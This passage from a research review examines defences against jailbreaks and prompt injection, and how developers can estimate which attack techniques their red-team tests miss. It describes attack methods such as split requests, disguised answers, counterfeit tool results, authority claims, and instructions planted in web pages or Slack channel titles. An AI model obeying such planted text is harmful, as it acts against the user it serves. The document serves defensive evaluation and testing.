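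A version from January 2026 judges each answer together with the conversation that led to it. Attackers had got past the older filters by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, or by having the model disguise its answer. In more than 1,700 hours of red teaming, no single attack got the new version to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. This is a strong result against human attackers who could adapt, and few of the other defences described here have been tested against such attackers. The new version refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

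But the contests were mainly about weapons of mass destruction, the same subject the constitution covered. If the constitution's writers leave out a kind of harm, the language model produces no examples of it, so the filters aren't trained to block it. The method also uses known attacks, because Anthropic rewrites its examples in their styles. When people found ways to split requests and disguise answers, Anthropic had to redesign the filters.

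Rules can also shape the model itself. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI described in December 2024, a model learns the text of its safety rules and is trained to reason about them before it answers. A defence by He and colleagues against prompt injection relies on the single rule that each action should serve the user's request. Both methods depend on the model being able to apply a general rule to a form of attack it has not seen.

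The model also has to interpret the rule correctly, as o1-preview's trouble with past-tense requests showed. More rules could settle such cases, but someone has to think of the cases first.

### Learning from undisguised requests

Most models already refuse a harmful request made in plain words. If a developer could strengthen whatever produces that refusal, the model might also refuse the same request in disguise. *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for this idea.

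Their method leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts the strength of its attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another. It selects 20% of the heads and multiplies each one's output by

α = exp[ λ · tanh( q·w / √d + b ) ]

Here q is the head's query, a list of d numbers that determines which parts of the text the head draws on. Training sets w and b. With λ equal to log 5, α stays between one fifth and five, so the method can weaken or strengthen a head's output but can't change its content. The method makes these adjustments only while the model reads the prompt.

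Obidov and colleagues trained five models on just 15 harmful requests, paired with refusals, and 15 harmless requests, paired with the models' usual answers. They then tested the models against nine types of attack, with 235 prompts of each. When the harmful examples were all in plain words, the models rejected 96.44% of attacks on average. When the examples also included human-written jailbreaks and GCG attacks, the average was almost the same, at 96.58%.

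The unprotected models already rejected about 71% of the attacks, so the improvement is about 25 percentage points. The models lost little usefulness. After training on plain requests, they refused 10.3% of harmless requests that contained alarming words, up from 8.6%, and still answered 98.5% of ordinary ones.

Attack examples still helped, though. Models trained only on human-written jailbreaks rejected 98.32% of attacks, letting through fewer than half as many as the models trained on plain requests. Training on plain requests also left some weak spots that are not visible in the average. In the PAIR attack, another language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt. DeepSeek-7B rejected 84.7% of PAIR attacks after training on plain requests and 98.3% after training on human-written jailbreaks.

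The choice of test attacks makes the average look more general than it is. Six of the nine types, including GCG, use the target's internal values to search for strings of text that break its refusals. A seventh is the plain harmful request. Only human-written jailbreaks and PAIR's prompts are very different from these, and no type is devoted to translation, past-tense questions or long conversations.

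Obidov and colleagues did try adaptive attackers, letting GCG and PAIR revise their attacks against the protected models, which had trained on plain requests. The protected models' rejection rate averaged 85.23% across the two attackers, compared with about 59% for the unprotected models. The table shows the results for PAIR.

| Model | Unprotected | Protected, fixed attacks | Protected, adaptive attacks |
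| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.5% | 98.3% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 37.9% | 84.7% | 72.3% |
| OpenChat-3.5-7B | 30.2% | 89.4% | 75.3% |
| Vicuna-13B | 47.2% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 57.9% | 97.4% | 89.4% |

On average, the protected models let through about 6% of PAIR's fixed attacks and 18% of its adaptive ones. The protection is real, but PAIR succeeded about three times as often when it could adapt. PAIR is an old method by 2026 standards, the models are small, and no people took part. Human attackers did far better than automated ones against the latent-trained model in 2024, so a contest with human attackers would be a valuable next test.

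The approach also depends on what the model already treats as harmful. Fifteen refusals can strengthen an existing tendency to refuse, but the model has no such tendency for harms it would help with when asked plainly.

### Limiting what an attack can do

Even a well-trained agent may have trouble telling an instruction from the text around it. Damianakis and Psounis cite research which found that when planted text imitates the user's style, models internally represent it as if the user had written it, even when it appears inside markers for a tool's output. They also describe a growing view that developers can contain prompt injection but probably never eliminate it.

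Some defences still depend on spotting or marking off the planted text, and they leave many vulnerabilities in place. In tests with ASPIRE that Damianakis and Psounis cite, three such defences removed 18.8%, 12.5% and 7.3% of the unique vulnerabilities. None reduced the number of injection methods that worked.

CaMeL, which researchers from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich presented in 2025, is designed to limit the consequences when a model is fooled. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the untrusted material and extracts what the program needs, such as a date or an address, but it can't use any tools. Separate software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks security policies before each action.

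Suppose a user asks an agent to find the ingredients on a recipe page and add them to the shopping list. The program's two steps, reading and adding, are fixed before the page is opened. An instruction planted on the page to forward the user's email can't add a third step, however the attacker words it. The design therefore requires a list of the things an attacker must not be able to cause, rather than a list of attack techniques.

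On the AgentDojo benchmark, an agent with CaMeL's protections completed 77% of its tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. The protections hinder some tasks more than others. If a user asks an agent to do whatever a colleague's latest email requests, the program can't specify the steps in advance, because they depend on the untrusted text. Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date, and users may have to approve actions that the policies don't settle. People who see many approval requests tend to approve them without reading them.

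The protection also covers only the harms in the threat model, which is the designers' account of what an attacker can do and wants to achieve. The planted line on the recipe page can still add bananas to the list, because the program is meant to add items. A planted line can also bias a comparison of two hotels without triggering any forbidden action. CaMeL isn't meant to stop jailbreaks either, since it treats the user's request as trustworthy.

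A policy can also permit a route that its writers didn't expect anyone to abuse, as happened in the attack on Anthropic's Cowork.

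## How can a developer estimate which attacks its tests leave out?

The red team that knew six attack techniques out of ten could not calculate its own coverage. Real developers have the same problem, but they can estimate how much is missing. They can compare their attacks with a published list, leave some attacks out of training to test the model on later, or infer the number of unseen techniques from how often known ones appear. Each method produces a number but has its own gaps.

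### Checking attacks against a list

In the simplest audit, the developer labels each of its attacks with the techniques it uses from a published list, then counts how many of the listed techniques were tried and how many worked at least once. Both counts are needed to distinguish a technique that nobody tried, which is a possible blind spot, from one that failed hundreds of times, which the model may resist.

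For prompt injection, a developer could use PIATLAS. Damianakis and Psounis built it by asking what an attacker can change about an injection while keeping the request the same. In their simplified account, a model reads the text, attributes it to a source, recognises an instruction, weighs the reasons to comply, judges the situation and chooses a form of answer. An attacker can interfere at each step, which gives six classes of attack. The class that changes the text's apparent source, for example, includes invented turns of a conversation and counterfeit tool results. (The published list has 131 sub-techniques under its 34 techniques, and AUTOPI's version adds one more for meaningless strings of characters.)

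For each scenario, AUTOPI starts with one ready-made injection, called the seed. A language model then writes an injection for each of the 132 sub-techniques, and three revised versions of each one that fails. That allows up to 1 + 132 × 4 = 529 attempts, though the search stops at its first success.

Damianakis and Psounis compared this sweep with a search that used all its attempts to rework the seed. They also ran two attackers built for a high success rate: PIMiner, which draws on a library of strategies, and CtH, which uses reinforcement learning. The target was Qwen3.6-35B, tested on 949 scenarios from AgentDojo.

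| Search | Attempts allowed per scenario | Scenarios broken | Techniques that worked, out of 34 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reworking the seed | 529 | 67.0% | 20 |
| Sweep of the list | 529 | 42.9% | 31 |
| PIMiner | 100 | 65.4% | 22 |
| CtH | 100 | 87.4% | 21 |

CtH had a higher success rate than the sweep, but more than 99% of its successful injections included a claim of authority. The sweep broke half as many scenarios but succeeded with ten more techniques, which a developer comparing only success rates would miss.

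Some of the sweep's lead comes from the comparison itself, since AUTOPI writes its attacks from the same list used to measure them. Damianakis and Psounis therefore used labellers that saw only the text of each attack, and compared 98 successes from each method. The sweep still led PIMiner narrowly, averaging 22.9 techniques to PIMiner's 20.4, while CtH averaged 16.5.

The sweep's attacks should make better training material because they cover a wider range, but Damianakis and Psounis didn't test this by training a defender on them.

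A developer also has to label the finished attacks, and can't just count the techniques it asked the attacker model to use. Of 132 successful injections from the sweep, only 103 showed the requested technique. Labelling introduces gaps too. A language model labelled the texts, and its provider's safety filter blocked 384 of 7,455 requests, so 119 texts dropped out of the count.

Low coverage can mean either a robust model or a weak attacker. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, the sweep succeeded in only six of 97 scenarios, and only nine techniques worked. The other 25 techniques may be harmless to Haiku, or they may need better-written injections than the mid-sized open model produced. High coverage can also mislead, because a technique counts the same whether it works in one scenario or in hundreds.

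### When the list runs out

Three techniques failed in AUTOPI's sweep but worked for one of the other attackers. Together, the attackers made all 34 techniques work against Qwen3.6-35B. At that point a developer can't use the list to find more techniques that work, although attackers may still have some that aren't on it.

The list is itself a product of people's imagination. Damianakis and Psounis call the six classes a "heuristic approximation" and set conditions for adding a seventh. One condition is that the new kind of attack has appeared in at least three independent public sources or incidents. This rule is sensible for a catalogue, but it keeps a new class off the list until people have used it or written about it several times.

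Full coverage is easier to reach when the list of categories is short. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose six categories of failure, including data theft and misuse of tools, and report full coverage of them in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They count a category as covered once a single prompt scores above a threshold. Their program found 47 vulnerabilities in GPT-OSS-20B, so it had many chances to cover all six. It is useful to know that the search didn't neglect any of them, but missing a kind of failure outside the six would not have lowered the score.

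### Mapping one agent's tools and data

By design, PIATLAS leaves out the attacker's goal and how an injection arrives, so a developer needs a different audit to find gaps in harms and settings. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes one that works on a single agent at a time.

ASPIRE reads the descriptions of the agent's tools and lists the places where an outsider could put text and the actions that could do damage. It then tests combinations of a consequence, a method and an environment, such as an unauthorised email caused by a fake action item in a calendar entry. Each combination that succeeds at least once counts as one vulnerability.

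Two language-model components propose the tests. One explores new combinations, and the other follows up on promising ones. Together they found 96 vulnerabilities, compared with 81 for exploring alone and 24 for following up alone. They also succeeded in 52.4% of tests, a higher rate than either achieved alone. A developer may therefore not have to choose between a high success rate and variety. However, the pair may also have run more tests, since each component can propose eight per round.

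The audit produces a map that marks each combination as confirmed, partly successful, failed or untested. The untested entries are the most useful because the developer can use them to decide what to try next. When an attempt fails, He, Mitra and colleagues record where it stalled, such as when the agent never opened the calendar, and don't treat the failure as proof of security.

ASPIRE also has an advantage over a list of techniques, because an agent's specification names its tools and data sources, which gives a complete list to measure coverage against. It reached 98.4% of the tools and all of the environments in its benchmarks. In one test, it put the whole injection in the title of an empty Slack channel, a place a human tester could easily forget.

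The attacks' consequences and methods still depend on what a language model generates. When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ran the attacks, its successes clustered on a few consequences and scored 0.593 for evenness on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.903 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. A developer who used the weaker model would miss whole groups of attacks, and the results wouldn't show that they were missing.

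### Leaving out one family of attacks

A list shows what a collection contains, but not how the model would respond to something outside it. A leave-one-family-out audit tests that directly:

1. Sort the attacks into families and remove every attack that uses one of them.
2. Train a copy of the model on the rest.
3. Attack the copy with the missing family, using an adaptive attacker.
4. Repeat for each family.

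The result means most beside two other success rates for the same family. Let u be the rate against a model with no adversarial training, f the rate after training on every family, and h the rate after training on every family except this one. The share of the protection that comes from the other families is then

T = (u − h) / (u − f)

Suppose a family of attacks succeeds in 60% of scenarios before training, 5% after full training, and 35% after training that leaves that family out. T is then (60 − 35)/(60 − 5), or about 45%, so training on the other families provides a little less than half of the protection. If T is near zero, training protects the model only against the families it includes.

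The audit takes a lot of compute because every family needs its own training run. With six families the developer trains seven models, including the one trained on everything, and with 34 techniques it trains 35. Removing a family also shrinks the training set, which may be enough to weaken the model. To rule that out, the developer can train a second model for each family, this time removing the same number of attacks at random, which brings the totals to 13 and 69. Repeating only the last stage of training, or using a smaller model, would take less compute, but the results might not hold for the model the developer releases.

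Real attacks are hard to sort into classes that can be held out, because most combine several techniques. Of the benchmark templates that Damianakis and Psounis labelled, 35% imitate a trusted source and 99% manipulate the instruction itself, so holding out either class would remove much of the data. Holding out a narrower family works better, provided the developer removes every attack that contains the technique. In the experiment with RL-Hammer's two templates, the attacker produced close copies of families that the researchers thought they had held out. A technique may also have appeared in the model's pretraining data, and later filtering cannot undo that exposure.

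Even a perfect version of this audit measures transfer only between attack families that somebody has thought of. An unknown family may differ more from the known families than the known ones differ from each other, so the result for the worst family is a better warning than the average across families.

### Leaving out everything after a date

A developer can also split the attacks by date. It might train a copy of the model on attacks reported by the end of 2025, then test it on techniques that first appeared in 2026. This measures the success rate of attacks that red teamers actually failed to foresee, and it requires one extra training run per date.

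The chat model R2D2 failed an accidental version of this test when its training on optimised strings did not protect it from past-tense requests.

The main difficulty is keeping the later attacks out of the training data. The base model's pretraining data also has to stop at the chosen date, or the model may already have seen discussions of the attacks in the test. A fixed set of later attacks can make the copy look too robust because attackers wrote them for other models, so the tester should adapt them to the copy. If attackers' methods change faster in the coming year than they did in the last one, the audit will underestimate how many attacks the tests leave out.

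### Comparing the finds of two teams

A developer can estimate how many attacks its tests miss by having two red teams work separately and counting the attacks that both find. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark one catch, release it, and count the marked fish in the next.

Suppose one team finds 40 techniques that work, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's techniques. If it found half of everything, its 30 techniques imply a total of 60. In general, if the teams find n₁ and n₂ techniques and share m of them, the estimated total is

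N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

The teams found 50 different techniques between them, so about 10 remain unseen.

The arithmetic also works for repeated runs of a single AI model. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) describes a benchmark in which models look for security flaws in software. Two runs of GLM-5.3 found 127 and 115 confirmed flaws, with 82 in common. The formula gives a total of about 178 flaws, and the two runs together found 160, which would leave only 18 undiscovered. But GLM-5.3 did both searches, so any flaw it can't recognise is missing from both runs and from the estimate.

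The method's main weakness is that it doesn't count techniques that neither team could have thought of. Suppose there are 40 of these besides the 60 techniques in the example, perhaps because nobody on either team speaks the right language. The teams still find 40 and 30 techniques and share 20, so the formula still gives a total of 60. The true number of unseen techniques is now 50 instead of 10, but the developer can't tell that from the data.

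The estimate is also too low when the teams are only somewhat alike. Suppose 100 techniques work, 25 obvious and 75 obscure, and each team has an 80% chance of finding each obvious one and a 20% chance of finding each obscure one. On average, each team finds 35 techniques, and 19 of those are found by both. The formula then gives 35 × 35 / 19, or about 64, instead of 100. Red teams probably resemble each other in this way because, as Weidinger and colleagues note, testers tend to gravitate towards familiar or easily exploited weaknesses.

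When the teams differ a great deal, the formula instead overestimates the total. If people and machines each find 70 of 100 techniques and miss entirely different ones, they share 40, and the formula gives about 122. Overestimating is safer than underestimating for a developer deciding whether to keep testing.

The estimate also depends on who decides whether two techniques are the same. If a stricter judge rejects five of the 20 matches, the estimated total rises from 60 to 80 and the number unseen from 10 to 25. The developer should therefore set the rules for matching before anyone counts the matches.

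### Learning from rare finds

Two other estimates need only one collection and a count of how often each technique appears. There are probably more techniques to find if testers keep finding ones they see only once, but the search may be nearly finished if every technique has appeared dozens of times.

Suppose the two teams' 50 techniques come from 900 successful attacks. Eighteen techniques appear once, six appear twice, and the other 26 appear more often. Write f₁ for the number seen once, f₂ for the number seen twice, and n for the number of attacks. An estimator that the statistician Anne Chao introduced in 1984 puts the number of unseen techniques at

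f₀ ≥ ((n − 1) / n) × f₁² / (2 × f₂) = (899 / 900) × 18² / 12 ≈ 27

The inequality comes from a short argument. Suppose technique i would turn up λᵢ times, on average, in a collection of this size. If the attacks are independent, the expected numbers of techniques seen never, once and twice are approximately

f₀ = Σ e^(−λᵢ), f₁ = Σ λᵢ e^(−λᵢ), f₂ = ½ Σ λᵢ² e^(−λᵢ)

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result about sums of products, then gives f₁² ≤ f₀ × 2f₂. Dividing both sides by 2f₂ gives the estimate, apart from the small correction for n. The two sides are equal only if all techniques are equally common. In practice some are far more common than others, so the formula gives a minimum for f₀.

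*The Rest is Silence* (2025), which applies the estimator to music catalogues, points out that a lower bound on the number unseen gives an upper bound on coverage. If at least 27 techniques are unseen, the total is at least 77, and the team has found at most 65% of them. With the two-team formula, the estimate was 83% for the same 50 techniques.

The Good–Turing estimate answers a different question: how likely is the next successful attack to use a technique that the team hasn't seen? It divides the number of techniques seen once by the number of attacks:

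f₁ / n = 18 / 900 = 2%

The two results are compatible. At least 27 techniques may be missing, but together they account for only about 2% of this team's attacks. If there are exactly 27, each would appear about once in 1,350 attacks on average. Even at 2%, the chance that at least one of the team's next 100 successful attacks uses a new technique is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

The 2% is also uncertain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes an error bound for independent samples, which McAllester and Ortiz proved in 2003. With probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate is within

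1/n + 2.42 × √( ln(4/γ) / n )

of the true chance. For 900 attacks and 95% confidence, this is about 17 percentage points, so the true chance could be anything from zero to 19%. The bound holds for every possible mix of techniques, so it is often pessimistic. Getting it down to two points would take about 64,000 attacks, which an attacker model could supply but a human team probably couldn't.

### How software testers use these estimates

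In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied both estimates to fuzzing, in which a program runs software on many generated inputs to find bugs. The "species" are the different paths an input can take through the code. Böhme ran a popular fuzzer called AFL on an image library for a week.

| Time | Inputs tried | Paths seen once | Paths seen twice | Chance that the next input finds a new path | Estimated share of paths found |
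| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 447 | 70 | 7 in a million | 77.6% |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | 95 | 42 | 0.8 in a million | 97.9% |

From these figures, a tester could reasonably conclude that the search was worth continuing after 12 hours, but that after 24 hours another day would probably add little. The tester couldn't have learned this from AFL's own display. At 24 hours it showed that AFL had found a new path only 31 seconds earlier, which made the search look far from finished.

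The estimates were less steady than the table suggests. The 12-hour figures imply a total of about 6,370 paths and the 24-hour figures about 5,200, but AFL had found 5,392 by the end of the week. One likely reason is that AFL builds new inputs from earlier ones that worked, so its samples aren't independent. Böhme calls this adaptive bias and found that the estimates still improved as testing went on.

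Red teamers have the same bias, and it is often stronger. They reuse what works, like the contestant who broke 21 scenarios with one fake simulation. These copies can make a search look more complete than it is. If a team adds 900 rewordings of its most common tricks to its 900 existing attacks, the Good–Turing estimate falls from 2% to 1%, although the team has learned nothing new. Removing near-copies before counting would help.

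### Uses on AI systems

Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to AI, mainly to ordinary failures rather than attacks. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) proposes a Good–Turing measure for deployed machine-learning systems. It counts situations that appear too rarely in the data to rely on, as well as those that never appear.

A developer who checks the estimate after every test and stops as soon as it looks low enough may be stopping when it is low only by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem.

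Their solution imagines a gambler who bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below some level u. Each test multiplies the gambler's money by

1 + λ(u − X)

where X is 1 if the test reveals a new kind of failure and 0 if it doesn't, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bet. As long as the true chance is u or higher, the bets are fair at best, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting sum. A gambler who gets there has therefore produced good evidence that the chance is below u, whenever the developer happens to look.

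With u at 2% and λ at 1, reaching that point takes 152 tests in a row without a new kind of failure. A single failure of a new kind would lose 98% of the money, so the full method averages over many bet sizes and starting times.

Li, Hays and colleagues tried the method on records of real coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds. They needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. A developer could count attack techniques in the same way, but the guarantee would cover only attacks drawn from the same source as the test.

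### Why the estimates don't bind an attacker

All these estimates describe what a particular search would find if it continued. Böhme notes in a footnote that the statistical claims hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate.

AUTOPI's experiments show how a developer could wrongly conclude that a search is complete. The search that reworked a seed found all 20 of its techniques within 100 attempts per scenario, then made up to 429 more without finding another. Yet the other 14 techniques on the list all worked against the same model when a different attacker tried them.

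The 2% Good–Turing estimate has the same limit, because it is the chance that this team's next attempt will use a new technique if the team keeps working as it has. An outsider who already knows one of the 27 missing techniques can use it in every attempt.

The method of Li, Hays and colleagues allows tests to differ from real use only if the developer knows how the two differ and can put a limit on the ratio P(x) / Q(x). Here P(x) is the probability of an input in real use, and Q(x) is its probability in testing. If an attacker uses an input that testing could never have produced, Q(x) is zero and no limit exists.

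A high estimate is therefore more informative than a low one. If the formulas estimate that 27 techniques are missing, the developer has good reason to keep looking. An estimate of zero shows only that this search has stopped finding new techniques, so the developer should try a different search.

### Independent teams and bounties

The most direct way to search differently is to use a new red team. For an audit, the developer should recruit this team separately and withhold both the existing attacks and the first team's brief. The developer should then count the working techniques that only the new team finds. A team of linguists might find more of these than a second team of security engineers, even if its overall success rate is lower.

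A bounty that pays in full only for techniques missing from the developer's collection could extend this to anyone who wants to try. If outsiders submit 60 valid attacks and three use a missing technique, 5% of the attacks used a technique new to the developer. This percentage is a better guide to real attackers than a Good–Turing estimate from the developer's own team, because it comes from people outside that team.

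Some of the most useful attackers may never take part, since a technique can be worth more to a criminal than the bounty pays. A month without new reports may mean only that the bounty is too low. A bounty limited to a fixed set of scenarios or forbidden questions also provides little evidence about any others.

### Replaying past incidents

A developer can use past incidents to check whether its testing would have caught real attacks. For each incident, the developer checks whether its collection included the technique on the day before disclosure, and whether anyone had by then tested both the route by which the text reached the agent and the way the data got out. The result is the share of incidents that meet all three conditions. Dated records matter because in hindsight almost any attack looks like something the team would have tried.

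A developer should ask about an attack's route and its technique separately, because many of the 13 incidents that Damianakis and Psounis examined depended more on the route than on the technique. Social pressure, a changed situation and a dictated form of answer each appeared in only two incidents, and disguised text appeared in one. In an attack on Slack's AI assistant, the attacker combined a plain instruction with a fake error message.

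The developer should then attack its current model with each incident's technique, adapting the text instead of only replaying it. Damianakis and Psounis reused AgentDojo's ready-made injection word for word on 41 scenarios from another benchmark, and it succeeded in none of them. When their program reworked the injection, with up to 529 attempts per scenario, it succeeded in 12. This method still can't cover attacks that nobody has disclosed.

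### What a developer should publish

Most developers publish a success rate, which doesn't show how many kinds of attack lie behind it. Damianakis and Psounis recommend reporting coverage and the results for each class of attack beside it. A few more figures would allow outsiders to make their own estimates:

- **The list of techniques, with its version.** Each entry should say whether the team tried the technique and whether it worked. The version matters because lists grow. Thirty-one techniques out of 34 is 91%, but if the list grows to 40, the same attacks cover 78%.
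- **The counts behind the estimates.** The number of successful attacks, and of techniques seen once and twice, are enough to calculate both the Chao and Good–Turing figures.
- **The overlap between teams.** Readers need to know how many techniques each team found, how many they shared, and whether the teams had the same training, tools or brief.
- **The worst result for a held-out family.** An average can hide the one family that still works.
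- **A discovery curve.** *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) plots the probability that testers have found a jailbreak against the number of strategies they have tried. Two models can end with the same success rate although one gave way much sooner, and the area under the curve captures the difference.

A similar curve for techniques would show whether the search was still finding new ones when it stopped. In AUTOPI's sweep, 24 techniques worked within 100 attempts per scenario and 31 within 529, so the sweep was probably worth continuing.

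Developers have a fair reason to withhold some of this information, because a list of untested techniques would show attackers where to start. They could still publish how many techniques a team saw only once, since that count doesn't name them, and let an outside auditor check the full list in private. Developers currently disclose much less than this. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Google DeepMind uses a system to attack Gemini 4 and rewards that system for finding new manipulation techniques, but has published neither its list of strategies nor any coverage figures.
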